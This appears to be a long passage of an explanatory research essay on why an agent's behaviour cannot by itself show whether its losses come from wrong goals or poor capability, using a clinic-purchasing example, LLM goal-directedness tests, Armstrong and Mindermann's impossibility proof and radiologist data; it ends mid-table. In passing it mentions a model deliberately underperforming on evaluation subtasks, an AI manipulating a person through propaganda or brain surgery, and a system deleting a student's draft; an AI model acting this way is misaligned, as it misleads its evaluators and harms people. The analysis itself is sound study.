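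A model that measures badly even in the subtask can still score 1, because the simulation will also pick badly.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps, and left a model out of a task's results if it failed to understand the task. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

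### What the tests found

Most of the models did not make full use of their capabilities, though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even they seemed to fall a little short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be sure. Several models scored about 1 on Cognitive Effort, which required no measuring.

The clearest sign of unused capability was that every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking any.

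Taking fewer measurements is sometimes reasonable. In a run of Information Gathering with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, saw that two were probably the highest, and measured only those two again. It took ten measurements and built the best possible tower. A standalone estimate gives no such opportunity to save effort, so some drop in the average number of measurements is sensible. Everitt and colleagues recognise that saving effort this way would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most models didn't.

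The building results show that the goal-directedness score differs from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also imperfect on Plan and Execute, but their goal-directedness on it was very high because they built as well within the larger task as they did separately.

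The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this order with two other signs of persistence. The first came from a task where a model had to build a 15-block tower, which fell down partway through, and could then give up or start again. How high the models built mostly matched the order, except for the Gemini models. The second was how many measurements a model took in the height-estimation subtask. The median number matched for all but Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the mean showed much less of a pattern because some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same command, which looks like persistence but probably isn't.

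Everitt and colleagues also tried using instructions to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it performed far below what its subtask results predicted. This is a little surprising, since the same model was close to full goal-directedness on that task in the main results.

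These scores describe models from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests on 2026 models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss the measure in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, but their experiment compares one model's moves on a grid with the best possible moves. Newer models may well use their capabilities more fully on five-block towers, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

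### What a low score could mean

Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks need less motivation than larger tasks. If a model also makes little effort on the subtasks, it will look less capable than it is, so R_c will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. They argue that the results support the assumption, since otherwise the models would have seemed fully goal-directed, or the length of the conversation would have explained the difference. To test whether length explained it, they had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse in long conversations on the Combined task.

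This is good evidence that the models tried harder on the subtasks, but it doesn't show that they tried as hard as they could. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements, averaged them and stopped, though it could have taken any number. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of measurements in this subtask as a sign of goal-directedness, so the subtask tests both ability and effort. A model that takes too few measurements will lower its own R_c, and some of the loss that belongs in the goal part will be counted in the capability part. A model that deliberately underperformed on the subtasks would make this error much larger.

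The assumption that a model sees how the subtasks fit together could lead to the opposite error. A model might measure and stack well but not realise that it should measure before it stacks. Its poor result would be a planning failure, which is a capability shortfall, but the score would count it as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that a model's first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

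Tests of other models give some reason not to assume that a model can combine the skills a task requires. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave open-source models examples of simple language and logic tasks, then asked them to combine the skills. The models generally had trouble recognising which skills they needed and putting them together, even when the examples spelled out the reasoning. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested may not have had the same trouble, because stacking blocks is a more familiar problem, but anyone using the method on a less familiar task would need to check.

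The score also depends on how the evaluator divides up the task. A model can score 1 with one set of subtasks and still have abilities that those subtasks don't test. Everitt and colleagues say that the best evidence comes from tasks that a model can solve only by using all of its abilities. To extend their conclusions to tasks that don't divide neatly, they assume that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The similar rankings across four tasks in one simulated world modestly support this assumption.

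Finally, they score only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and it could take few measurements because it pursues those aims effectively. A low score can therefore come from weak pursuit of the right goal or strong pursuit of another one. The clinic's −0.71 comes from strong pursuit of discounts, but the clinic would have to guess that discounts were the goal. Even a correct guess would not produce a score. Given the agent's beliefs, the best discount it can get is 60. It gets 60, and random orders would also average 60, so its goal-directedness towards discounts is zero divided by zero.

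## Why behaviour does not determine the split

Every split of the clinic's loss so far has relied on knowing what the agent wanted and believed. A clinic manager would see only that the agent bought from Y. She could work out that this lost the clinic 45 points, but at least three quite different agents would have made the same purchase.

| Agent | Objective | Beliefs | Goal part | Capability part |
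|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount-seeker | The highest discount | W delivers late, Z is out of stock | 15 or 80 | 30 or −35 |
| Loyal agent | The clinic's | W delivers late, X has recalled its products, Z is out of stock | 0 | 45 |
| Brand-lover | Y's brand | True | 45 | 0 |

The discount-seeker is the original agent, whose figures depend on the order of correction. The loyal agent rules out X and Z and thinks W is worth only 50, so Y looks best at 55. It already has the clinic's objective, so the goal part of its loss is zero in either order. The brand-lover knows all the facts and would buy from Y anyway.

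The three agents need different repairs, but one purchase can't tell the manager which of them she has.

### Any objective fits any behaviour

No record of purchases is long enough to determine the split by itself, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wanted to know whether an AI system could learn what humans want from what humans do, but their proof uses no facts about humans and applies equally to the policy of an AI agent.

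They describe an agent by two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes everything that affects how well the agent pursues its reward, such as false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

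p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so watching the agent would teach her nothing more.

Their first result is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function, including R.

This example shows what the observer is missing, even though nobody would build such a planner. Behaviour reveals the planner's output for the agent's reward function, but the corrected-objective counterfactual requires its output for the principal's. Unless the two reward functions are the same, π does not constrain that output. With the clinic's objective, the agent might buy from any of the four suppliers, so the goal part could be 45, 15, 0 or −35 if the objective is corrected first.

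Armstrong and Mindermann list three extreme pairs that fit every policy, which they call degenerate:

- The reward is zero for everything, and an "indifferent" planner returns π regardless. This agent wants nothing.
- The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and a "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This agent wants to do exactly what it does, much like the brand-lover.
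- The reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and an "anti-greedy" planner takes the action with the lowest reward. This agent always does what it likes least.

The anti-greedy pair is the greedy one with both parts reversed, and the same reversal works on any pair. Let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

so the reversed pair produces the same policy as the original. The reversed discount-seeker wants the lowest possible discount and consistently picks the supplier it thinks will serve this aim worst. It places the same orders as the original agent in every situation, but its loss divides differently.

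| Pair | Goal part and capability part, objective first | Goal part and capability part, capability first |
|---|---|---|
| Discount-seeker | 15 and 30 | 80 and −35 |
| Reversed discount-seeker | 45 and 0 | 0 and 45 |
| Indifferent planner | 0 and 45 | 38.75 and 6.25 |
| Greedy planner | 45 and 0 | 45 and 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner | −35 and 80 | 36.7 and 8.3 |

These figures assume that an agent with a faultless capability chooses at random between suppliers it likes equally. The reversed discount-seeker's result comes from its false beliefs. With the clinic's objective, it would look for the worst supplier and buy from W, which it wrongly thinks is worth only 50. With a faultless capability instead, it would look for the lowest discount, which W also offers, so either change alone recovers the whole loss.

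Some ambiguities about an agent's objective can be ignored or resolved. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so nobody needs to know which version it has. If the agent is known to act optimally, watching it in enough different environments can separate objectives that agree in one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that neither approach is enough if the agent's rationality is also unknown.

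### Acting on an unknown objective

The ambiguity can harm someone who has to act on the answer. Suppose the clinic wants a new agent to learn its values by watching the manager place orders herself. If the new agent assumes nothing about how well she plans, her orders fit both the clinic's real values and a reversed set in which each supplier is worth 120 minus its real value.

| Supplier | Real value | Mirror image |
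|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 20 |
| X | 70 | 50 |
| Y | 55 | 65 |
| Z | 20 | 100 |

Each supplier's two values add up to 120, and the best purchase is worth 100 in both columns. The two possible losses from any purchase therefore add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. This means the new agent cannot guarantee a loss below 40, which is half the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin between W and Z would lose 40 on average in both cases. But the mirror image is only one of many objectives that fit the orders. If the clinic valued W and Z at 20 and X at 100, the coin toss would lose the full 80.

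The general result uses regret, which is the value loss of a policy when a reward function R measures value. For any policy π,

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all policies π′ as well. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this for agents that see an unreliable reward signal, by pairing each reward function with its mirror image. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The robot might suspect that the shower reading is false. But if it knows nothing about how errors arise, it has just as much reason to suspect the reading it gets for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over by treating a person's imperfect behaviour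 as the unreliable signal.

The ambiguity also affects how the loss is measured, because an evaluator who infers the principal's utility from her behaviour faces the same problem with her as with the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an AI system that uses propaganda or brain surgery to make a person pursue something new. In one compatible pair, she is still rational and her reward function includes the new pursuit. In another, she keeps her old reward function and her planning has been overridden. She lost nothing from the manipulation under the first description, but may have lost a great deal under the second. Wei Dai worries about AI systems corrupting human values, and the person's behaviour alone therefore can't reveal whether this has happened.

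The regret result is about the worst case, so it matters less to someone who can dismiss some objectives as very unlikely. If the new agent gave the mirror image a probability of one in a million, and had no other doubts about the clinic's values, it would buy from W. But it would have to base that probability on something other than the orders.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

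Scientists deal with similar problems by preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and a researcher normally chooses a smooth one. An observer could likewise give more probability to simpler planner-reward pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. In a compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A program that outputs the pair therefore needs only a short addition to output the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

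The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum and so are among the simplest that fit, because a program that outputs π needs only a short addition to produce any of them. For the indifferent planner, the addition is a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward and follow π.

Suppose the discount-seeker is written as two files of code. The objective file contains the rule that values each supplier by its discount, and the planner file contains the beliefs and the search for the best supplier. A programmer could move the rule into the planner file and leave the objective file empty. The code would be about as long and would place the same orders, but it would now describe an agent with no objective and a planner that happens to pick high discounts. The length of the code therefore does not show which file the rule belongs in.

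Simplicity does not rule out the reversed pair either, because that pair needs only two extra minus signs. Programmers write the same optimisation with either a reward function to maximise or a loss function to minimise, and neither version is noticeably shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the pair people would recognise as correct is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, seeing the irrelevant last digits of their social security numbers changed the prices people offered for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct description of their planning would have to include that difference. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. If this is right, a preference for simplicity will favour the wrong pairs.

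The formal proof covers only part of this argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0 and all the others are enormously long. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, but the designer can make that constant as large as they like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps from one pair to another add at most c bits, where c seems intuitively low. How to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

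Even a low c may matter more than it seems. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits would make one pair about a million times as probable as another. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" could then have very different probabilities. The prior could therefore favour one of them, but there is no obvious reason it would favour the correct one.

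The claim about the correct pair is also only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define this formally, because a definition would probably solve the whole problem. They argue instead that these judgements are intricate and vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. When researchers posed a well-known puzzle in decision theory, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have searched for a very long time without finding a simple rule for separating goals from biases.

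The claim that the correct pair of goals and planning method is more complex than the degenerate pairs is the easiest part of the argument to dispute. If a person's brain really does combine goals with flawed planning, the correct pair can contain a lot of detail and still be the shortest way to produce the policy. It would then be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, and simplicity would not help an observer choose between them.

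Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much either. If programs also have to run fast, the indifferent planner does as well as before, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the empty reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner.

People can judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs, not derived from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour. Evaluators can likewise restrict the planners they consider, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that inference with a wrong model of someone's irrationality can be worse than no inference at all.

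### Corrected information is another input

Besides watching the agent, the clinic manager could send it an accurate report on all four suppliers and see what it buys next. If the agent believes the report, a discount-seeker will switch to Z, a loyal agent will switch to W, and a brand-lover will stay with Y. It seems she could then tell which of the three she has.

But the report is just another input to the policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a "situation" can include the agent's whole history. If it does, π already specifies what the agent does after each possible report or instruction, so their proof covers those responses too.

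Suppose the agent buys from Z after reading the report. It may have wanted discounts all along. Or it may want whatever the clinic wants, and have taken the unexpected report on suppliers as a sign that the clinic was trying to save money. In the second case, the agent would be wrong about what the clinic wants, and the 80 points it now loses would be a capability shortfall.

If the agent buys from W instead, it may be loyal, or it may seek discounts until someone from the clinic writes to it and then aim to please. In that case, the report would have changed its objective, and the first purchase would still be a case of goal divergence. The manager can draw a conclusion about the first purchase from the second only by assuming that the objective stayed the same.

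This assumption is often fair, especially if nobody has modified the software between the two orders. It is less secure for a language model that takes its goals from text, since the report is also text and could change those goals. Even when the assumption holds, it is not sufficient, because the indifferent planner has the same empty objective before and after the report. The manager also has to assume something about how the agent uses information, as does anyone who runs experiments with corrected information on trained systems.

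In practice, nobody observes the whole policy, which adds to the problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who already knows the agent's objective. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment and chooses the action that is best according to its own model. Even then, the observer may be unable to determine the agent's beliefs from its behaviour there.

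In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. During training, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree with all of the training data, including how often each treatment works at each blood pressure. They differ about what would happen if a second drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at the higher of two levels:

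| Model | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 40% |

An AI would give these patients treatment 1 if it believed the first model and treatment 0 if it believed the second. If it believed the first model but the second were true, this error would lose half of the patients whom treatment 0 would have helped on average. The observer would have had no sign of the false belief before the second drug became available.

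Uncertainty about the objective makes the prediction harder still. Bellot and colleagues measure how strongly the AI prefers treatment 1 to treatment 0 for these patients, on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer who knows the objective can infer only that the figure is at least −0.4, so she can't rule out either treatment. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, and she knows only that this idea agrees with the medical test at least 90% of the time when the test indicates health, the lower limit falls to −0.64. If she knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the test, the limit is −1, the bottom of the scale.

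With the right additional knowledge, behaviour can reveal a great deal about beliefs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts goals from its user, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that, for every goal with up to n steps of this kind, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. By giving it a choice between two goals and watching which one it pursues, an algorithm can then estimate the probability P that an action will have a given result. The error is at most

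√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.5, δ at 0.1 and n at 101, this is about 0.07.

This works because the agent pursues the goals it receives. The clinic's discount-seeker might ignore them, in which case the guarantee would not apply. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method needs two of the three to find the third, but someone who only watches an agent has just its policy.

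### Separating probability from utility

Even a perfectly rational agent's beliefs are hard to separate from its values, a problem decision theorists have known about for decades. In the standard theory, an agent assigns a probability p(s) to each possible state of the world s and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The difficulty arises when utility depends on the state, as when an umbrella is worth more in the rain.

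Suppose the clinic's agent must choose between two glove contracts. The strike contract delivers 20 boxes if there is a port strike next month and none otherwise. The normal contract delivers 10 boxes if there is no strike and none otherwise. The true probability of a strike is 20%, and a box is worth 1 point to the clinic whether or not there is a strike. The strike contract is therefore worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and the normal contract 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent chooses the strike contract, which loses the clinic 4 points.

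The agent may value boxes as the clinic does but wrongly believe that a strike is 50% likely. It then expects 10 points from the strike contract and 5 from the normal one, so the whole loss comes from a capability shortfall. Or it may know that the probability is 20% but value a box four times as much during a strike. The strike contract is then worth 16 points to it (0.2 × 4 × 20) and the normal contract is worth 8, so the whole loss comes from goal divergence.

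Offering the agent more contracts of this kind would not help. Both descriptions give equal weight to a box during a strike and a box without one, so they predict the same choice every time. The general reason is that

Σ p(s) u(s, x) = Σ q(s) [p(s)/q(s)] u(s, x)

where u(s, x) is the utility of act x in state s, and q is any other set of probabilities that gives every possible state some chance. An observer can replace the agent's probabilities with almost any others and adjust the utilities to compensate.

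One response is to require that a prize have the same utility in every state. The statistician Leonard Savage included such a condition in his 1954 axioms, which yield a single set of probabilities. But it is not always obvious what counts as the same prize, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), using prizes in two currencies.

In a version with two states and invented numbers, a pound is worth $1 in state 1 and $2 in state 2. The agent is indifferent between winning $1 in state 1 and winning $1 in state 2. If a dollar has the same utility in both states, the agent must think the states are equally likely. But $1 in state 2 is only 50p, so the agent is also indifferent between winning £1 in state 1 and winning 50p in state 2. If utility is proportional to the number of pounds, at the same rate in both states, the agent must think state 2 is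 twice as likely as state 1. The same preferences are therefore consistent with a probability of a half or a third for state 1, depending on which currency the observer assumes has the same utility in both states.

One of these probabilities may still better describe what the agent believes. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If so, there can be a fact about what an agent believes that its choices don't reveal.

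### Networks without labelled parts

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These objectives are opposites, yet both explain the call. When the agent is software, an evaluator can also look inside it, which sometimes helps to tell such explanations apart.

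If Alice were a program, her code could settle the question. A money-seeking program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while a flattering program would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But this works only if a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability.

A trained neural network lacks even unreliable labels such as variable names. It is a large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the outputs score well. Training doesn't require the network to store its objective separately from its beliefs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised the corresponding problem about people in a discussion with Armstrong. He guessed that even a perfect model of a human brain would not help without a function that turned it into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases.

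Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. Their proof doesn't identify a component that someone could take out and replace, so it doesn't supply the missing labels.

Some model-based agents have one module that predicts the results of each action, another that scores those results, and a search routine that looks for the action with the best score. If the clinic's agent were built this way, a developer could make the two corrections by swapping modules. She could replace the scoring module with one that uses the clinic's values and find that the agent bought from X. She could then restore the original scoring module, install an accurate prediction module, and find that the agent bought from Z.

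Even these replacements need care. If the prediction module had learned to forecast only discounts and stock, there would be no forecast of late deliveries to score with the clinic's values. Search routines may also store estimates of future reward, which would reflect the old objective until someone recalculated them.

In a network without separate modules for its objective and beliefs, the closest substitute for replacing one of them is further training, which can change both. Suppose a developer wants to correct only the agent's objective, and rewards it for purchases that the clinic values until it buys from W. The agent may also learn from the rewards that W is better than it thought. If she assumes that only the objective has changed, she will record a value of 100 instead of 70. She will then attribute all 45 points of lost value to goal divergence, although correcting the objective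 first should attribute 15 to goal divergence and 30 to capability shortfall. The agent may not even have adopted the clinic's objective, since a habit of ordering from W would earn the same reward. Similarly, training meant to correct the agent's beliefs could change its objective if the documents that contain the facts also convey somebody's priorities.

There may also be no single objective to correct. A network trained on many tasks might look for discounts when an order form mentions the budget and for reliable delivery when it mentions patients. An observer could describe this behaviour as some planner pursuing one reward function that depends on the form's wording. But to correct that function, the developer would have to change how the agent responds to every possible wording, which is hardly different from writing a new policy.

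## Assumptions and data that narrow the possible splits

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees everything an agent would do but assumes nothing about how it plans. Researchers who study real decisions usually add either an assumption about the agent's errors or data on how its decisions turned out. Either can rule out most of the competing explanations, but the answer then depends on whether the added assumption or data is correct.

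### Listing the possible errors in advance

One approach is to list the errors an agent might make and find the combination of goals and errors that best explains its behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for simulated people looking for lunch on a small grid. Each candidate explanation θ specifies what the person values, which restaurants she thinks are open, how impatient she is, whether she foresees her own temptations and how randomly she acts. After she takes a sequence of actions a, Bayes' rule gives

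P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

so an explanation gains probability if a person of that description would have been likely to act that way.

In one example, a woman takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes just before she gets there. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to a branch of the shop closer to where she started. The model explains her route by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Such discounting can reverse a preference as a reward gets closer.

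Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 1 and she acts without randomness. A doughnut is worth 8 to her on arrival and −4 one step later, when she regrets it. The café is worth 2 on arrival and an unknown x one step later. At the start, the nearer doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the café is 8. She heads for the café, so

2/9 + x/10 > 8/6 − 4/7, which means x > 5.4

When she is one step from the other doughnut shop, the café is still 3 steps away. She chooses the doughnut, so

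2/4 + x/5 < 8/2 − 4/3, which means x < 10.8

Without discounting, the café is therefore worth between 7.4 and 12.8 to her and the doughnut 4, so she prefers the café even though she ate the doughnut.

This conclusion depends on treating her impatience as a planning error. Someone could object that she wanted the doughnut more when she reached the shop, and so made no mistake. We can't tell from her route which view is right, because the model defines her preferences as the undiscounted values.

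The method also handles false beliefs, but it doesn't always give a single answer. A person who takes a longer route to the café may be avoiding the doughnuts, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles if she was sure the shop was open, but it's no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's. When an agent chose doughnuts on two of three trips, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model that left out impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so they may have been evenly divided. Even a clear majority would have shown only that the model's reasoning resembles people's, and Evans and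 colleagues wanted a better standard than human judgement.

The clinic manager could use the same method with a short list. Suppose she considers only the discount-seeker, the loyal agent and the brand-lover, and thinks them equally likely. The purchase from Y doesn't change these probabilities, because all three would have made it. Suppose Y then cuts its discount to 45 but improves its service, so Y is still worth 55 to the clinic. Only the discount-seeker would switch to X. If the agent switches, the manager can conclude that the goal part of the original loss was 15 and the capability part 30, with the objective corrected first. If her list had also included the reversed discount-seeker, which seeks low discounts and plans backwards, she could not have ruled out that agent, for which the goal part is 45.

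A system can reach a harmful conclusion if its list of possible errors omits the one a person actually made. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system whose list included only impatience might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he could do it again.

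Errors can also make goals easier to infer if the observer models the errors correctly. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan, a rational person near a hole moves away from it no matter which rewards are nearby, so her move does not reveal which reward she prefers. An optimist risks falling in and goes for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

It is hard to know which errors to put on the list for an AI agent. Psychologists have studied human impatience and overconfidence for decades, but a trained network may make errors that no person would.

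### Learning the errors where the objective is known

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data. An observer who knows what someone wants in some tasks can learn how that person turns goals into actions, then use this to infer what they want in other tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version that chose its actions partly at random. For each type, a neural network learned the agent's planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. They scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing them.

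They also tested a version with no known rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour. This assumes the agent is close to optimal.

| How the observer models the agent's planning | Average share of the best possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns it without known rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
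| Assumes better actions are more likely (network) | 79.7% |
| Assumes perfect planning (network) | 67.0% |
| Assumes perfect planning (exact calculation) | 71.9% |
| Learns it without known rewards or a starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. The method without a starting point was better at predicting behaviour. When the agent was a perfect planner, this method predicted 72.4% of the agent's actions in grids with the walls moved, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. The rewards it inferred were still almost worthless, so accurate predictions are poor evidence that an observer has found the right objective.

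Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by using a neural network instead of an exact calculation. For a perfect planner, the exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. The exact calculation also did better for every type of error when the agent did not act randomly. But it recovered only 8.7% for an otherwise perfect planner that acted partly at random, which is why its average is lower than either successful learning method's. Their conclusion is therefore justified only for agents that behave fairly consistently.

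The method assumes that the agent plans in the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The method can also fail when the known tasks don't reveal an error that matters in other tasks. Suppose the clinic manager knows that the agent's goal in a set of practice orders is to get discounts. It never buys from Z, so she learns that it thinks Z is out of stock. She can't learn that it also thinks W delivers late, because lateness doesn't affect the discount. She would then predict that an agent with the clinic's objective would buy from W, and calculate a goal part of 45 instead of 15.

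For AI agents, the harder requirement is knowing the objective in even one task. Shah and colleagues could rely on what people generally know about one another's aims. An evaluator can tell an AI agent what to pursue, but part of what she is testing is whether it does so. The version without known rewards avoids this problem by assuming that the agent is nearly optimal, but under that assumption most of any large loss counts as goal divergence before she looks at the evidence.

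### Radiologists who read similar patients

Data on outcomes can separate poor judgement from unusual priorities without a list of errors. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. They define skill as how accurately a radiologist's reading reflects whether the patient has pneumonia, and preferences as how much worse she considers a missed case than an unnecessary diagnosis. She diagnoses pneumonia when the evidence passes a threshold, which she sets lower if she is more worried about missed cases.

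If two radiologists have equal skill and similar patients, the one who diagnoses more people can't miss more cases, and each extra diagnosis prevents at most one miss. With P for the share of patients diagnosed and FN for the share with missed pneumonia, this means that for radiologists j and k

−1 ≤ (FN_j − FN_k) / (P_j − P_k) ≤ 0

Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients. The first diagnoses 90 and misses 8 cases, while the second diagnoses 120 and misses 12. A difference in caution can't explain this, so the second must be less skilled.

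Chan and colleagues used records from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where whoever is on call usually reads the next X-ray, so patients are assigned almost at random among radiologists working at the same place and time. The 2021 working paper covers about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists. It counts a case as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days. False alarms were harder to identify, because doctors often cannot tell whether patients had pneumonia once they have taken antibiotics.

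A patient's chance of a diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. Radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also missed more cases, so the radiologists could not all have been equally skilled.

The analysis would be weaker if hospitals sent harder patients to particular radiologists, who would then look less skilled than they were. Chan and colleagues therefore repeated it at the 44 of 104 sites where patients' ages showed no sign of uneven assignment, and found an even stronger relationship. The relationship also held under all 1,024 combinations of controls they tried for patients' characteristics.

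The estimates of how much skill and preferences matter depend on assuming that the radiologists' readings follow a particular statistical form, and that each radiologist knows how common pneumonia is and how accurate she is, and sets the best threshold for her preferences. On these assumptions, the average radiologist considers a missed case 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Because missing a case is so much worse, a less skilled radiologist does well to diagnose more often, so a high diagnosis rate need not mean unusual preferences. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

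These estimates depend more on assumptions than the finding that skill differs does. As with the clinic's glove contracts, a radiologist who thought the odds of pneumonia were twice their true value would make the same decisions as one who knew the odds but considered a miss twice as bad as the first did. Chan and colleagues assume that the radiologists' beliefs are true, so they would count the first radiologist's false belief as a preference.

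*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* separates accuracy from willingness to diagnose cancer in six examiners who classified salivary gland tumours. The two least accurate examiners were also the most willing to call a tumour malignant. They might have feared missing cancer more than the others did, or overestimated how common it is.

The 39% is also a share of the differences between radiologists, not of one radiologist's loss. With estimates of her skill and preferences, we could calculate the share of her loss too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The hospital considers a missed case 7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and the radiologist considers it 3 times as bad.

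| Radiologist's priorities | Readings | Unnecessary diagnoses | Missed cases | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
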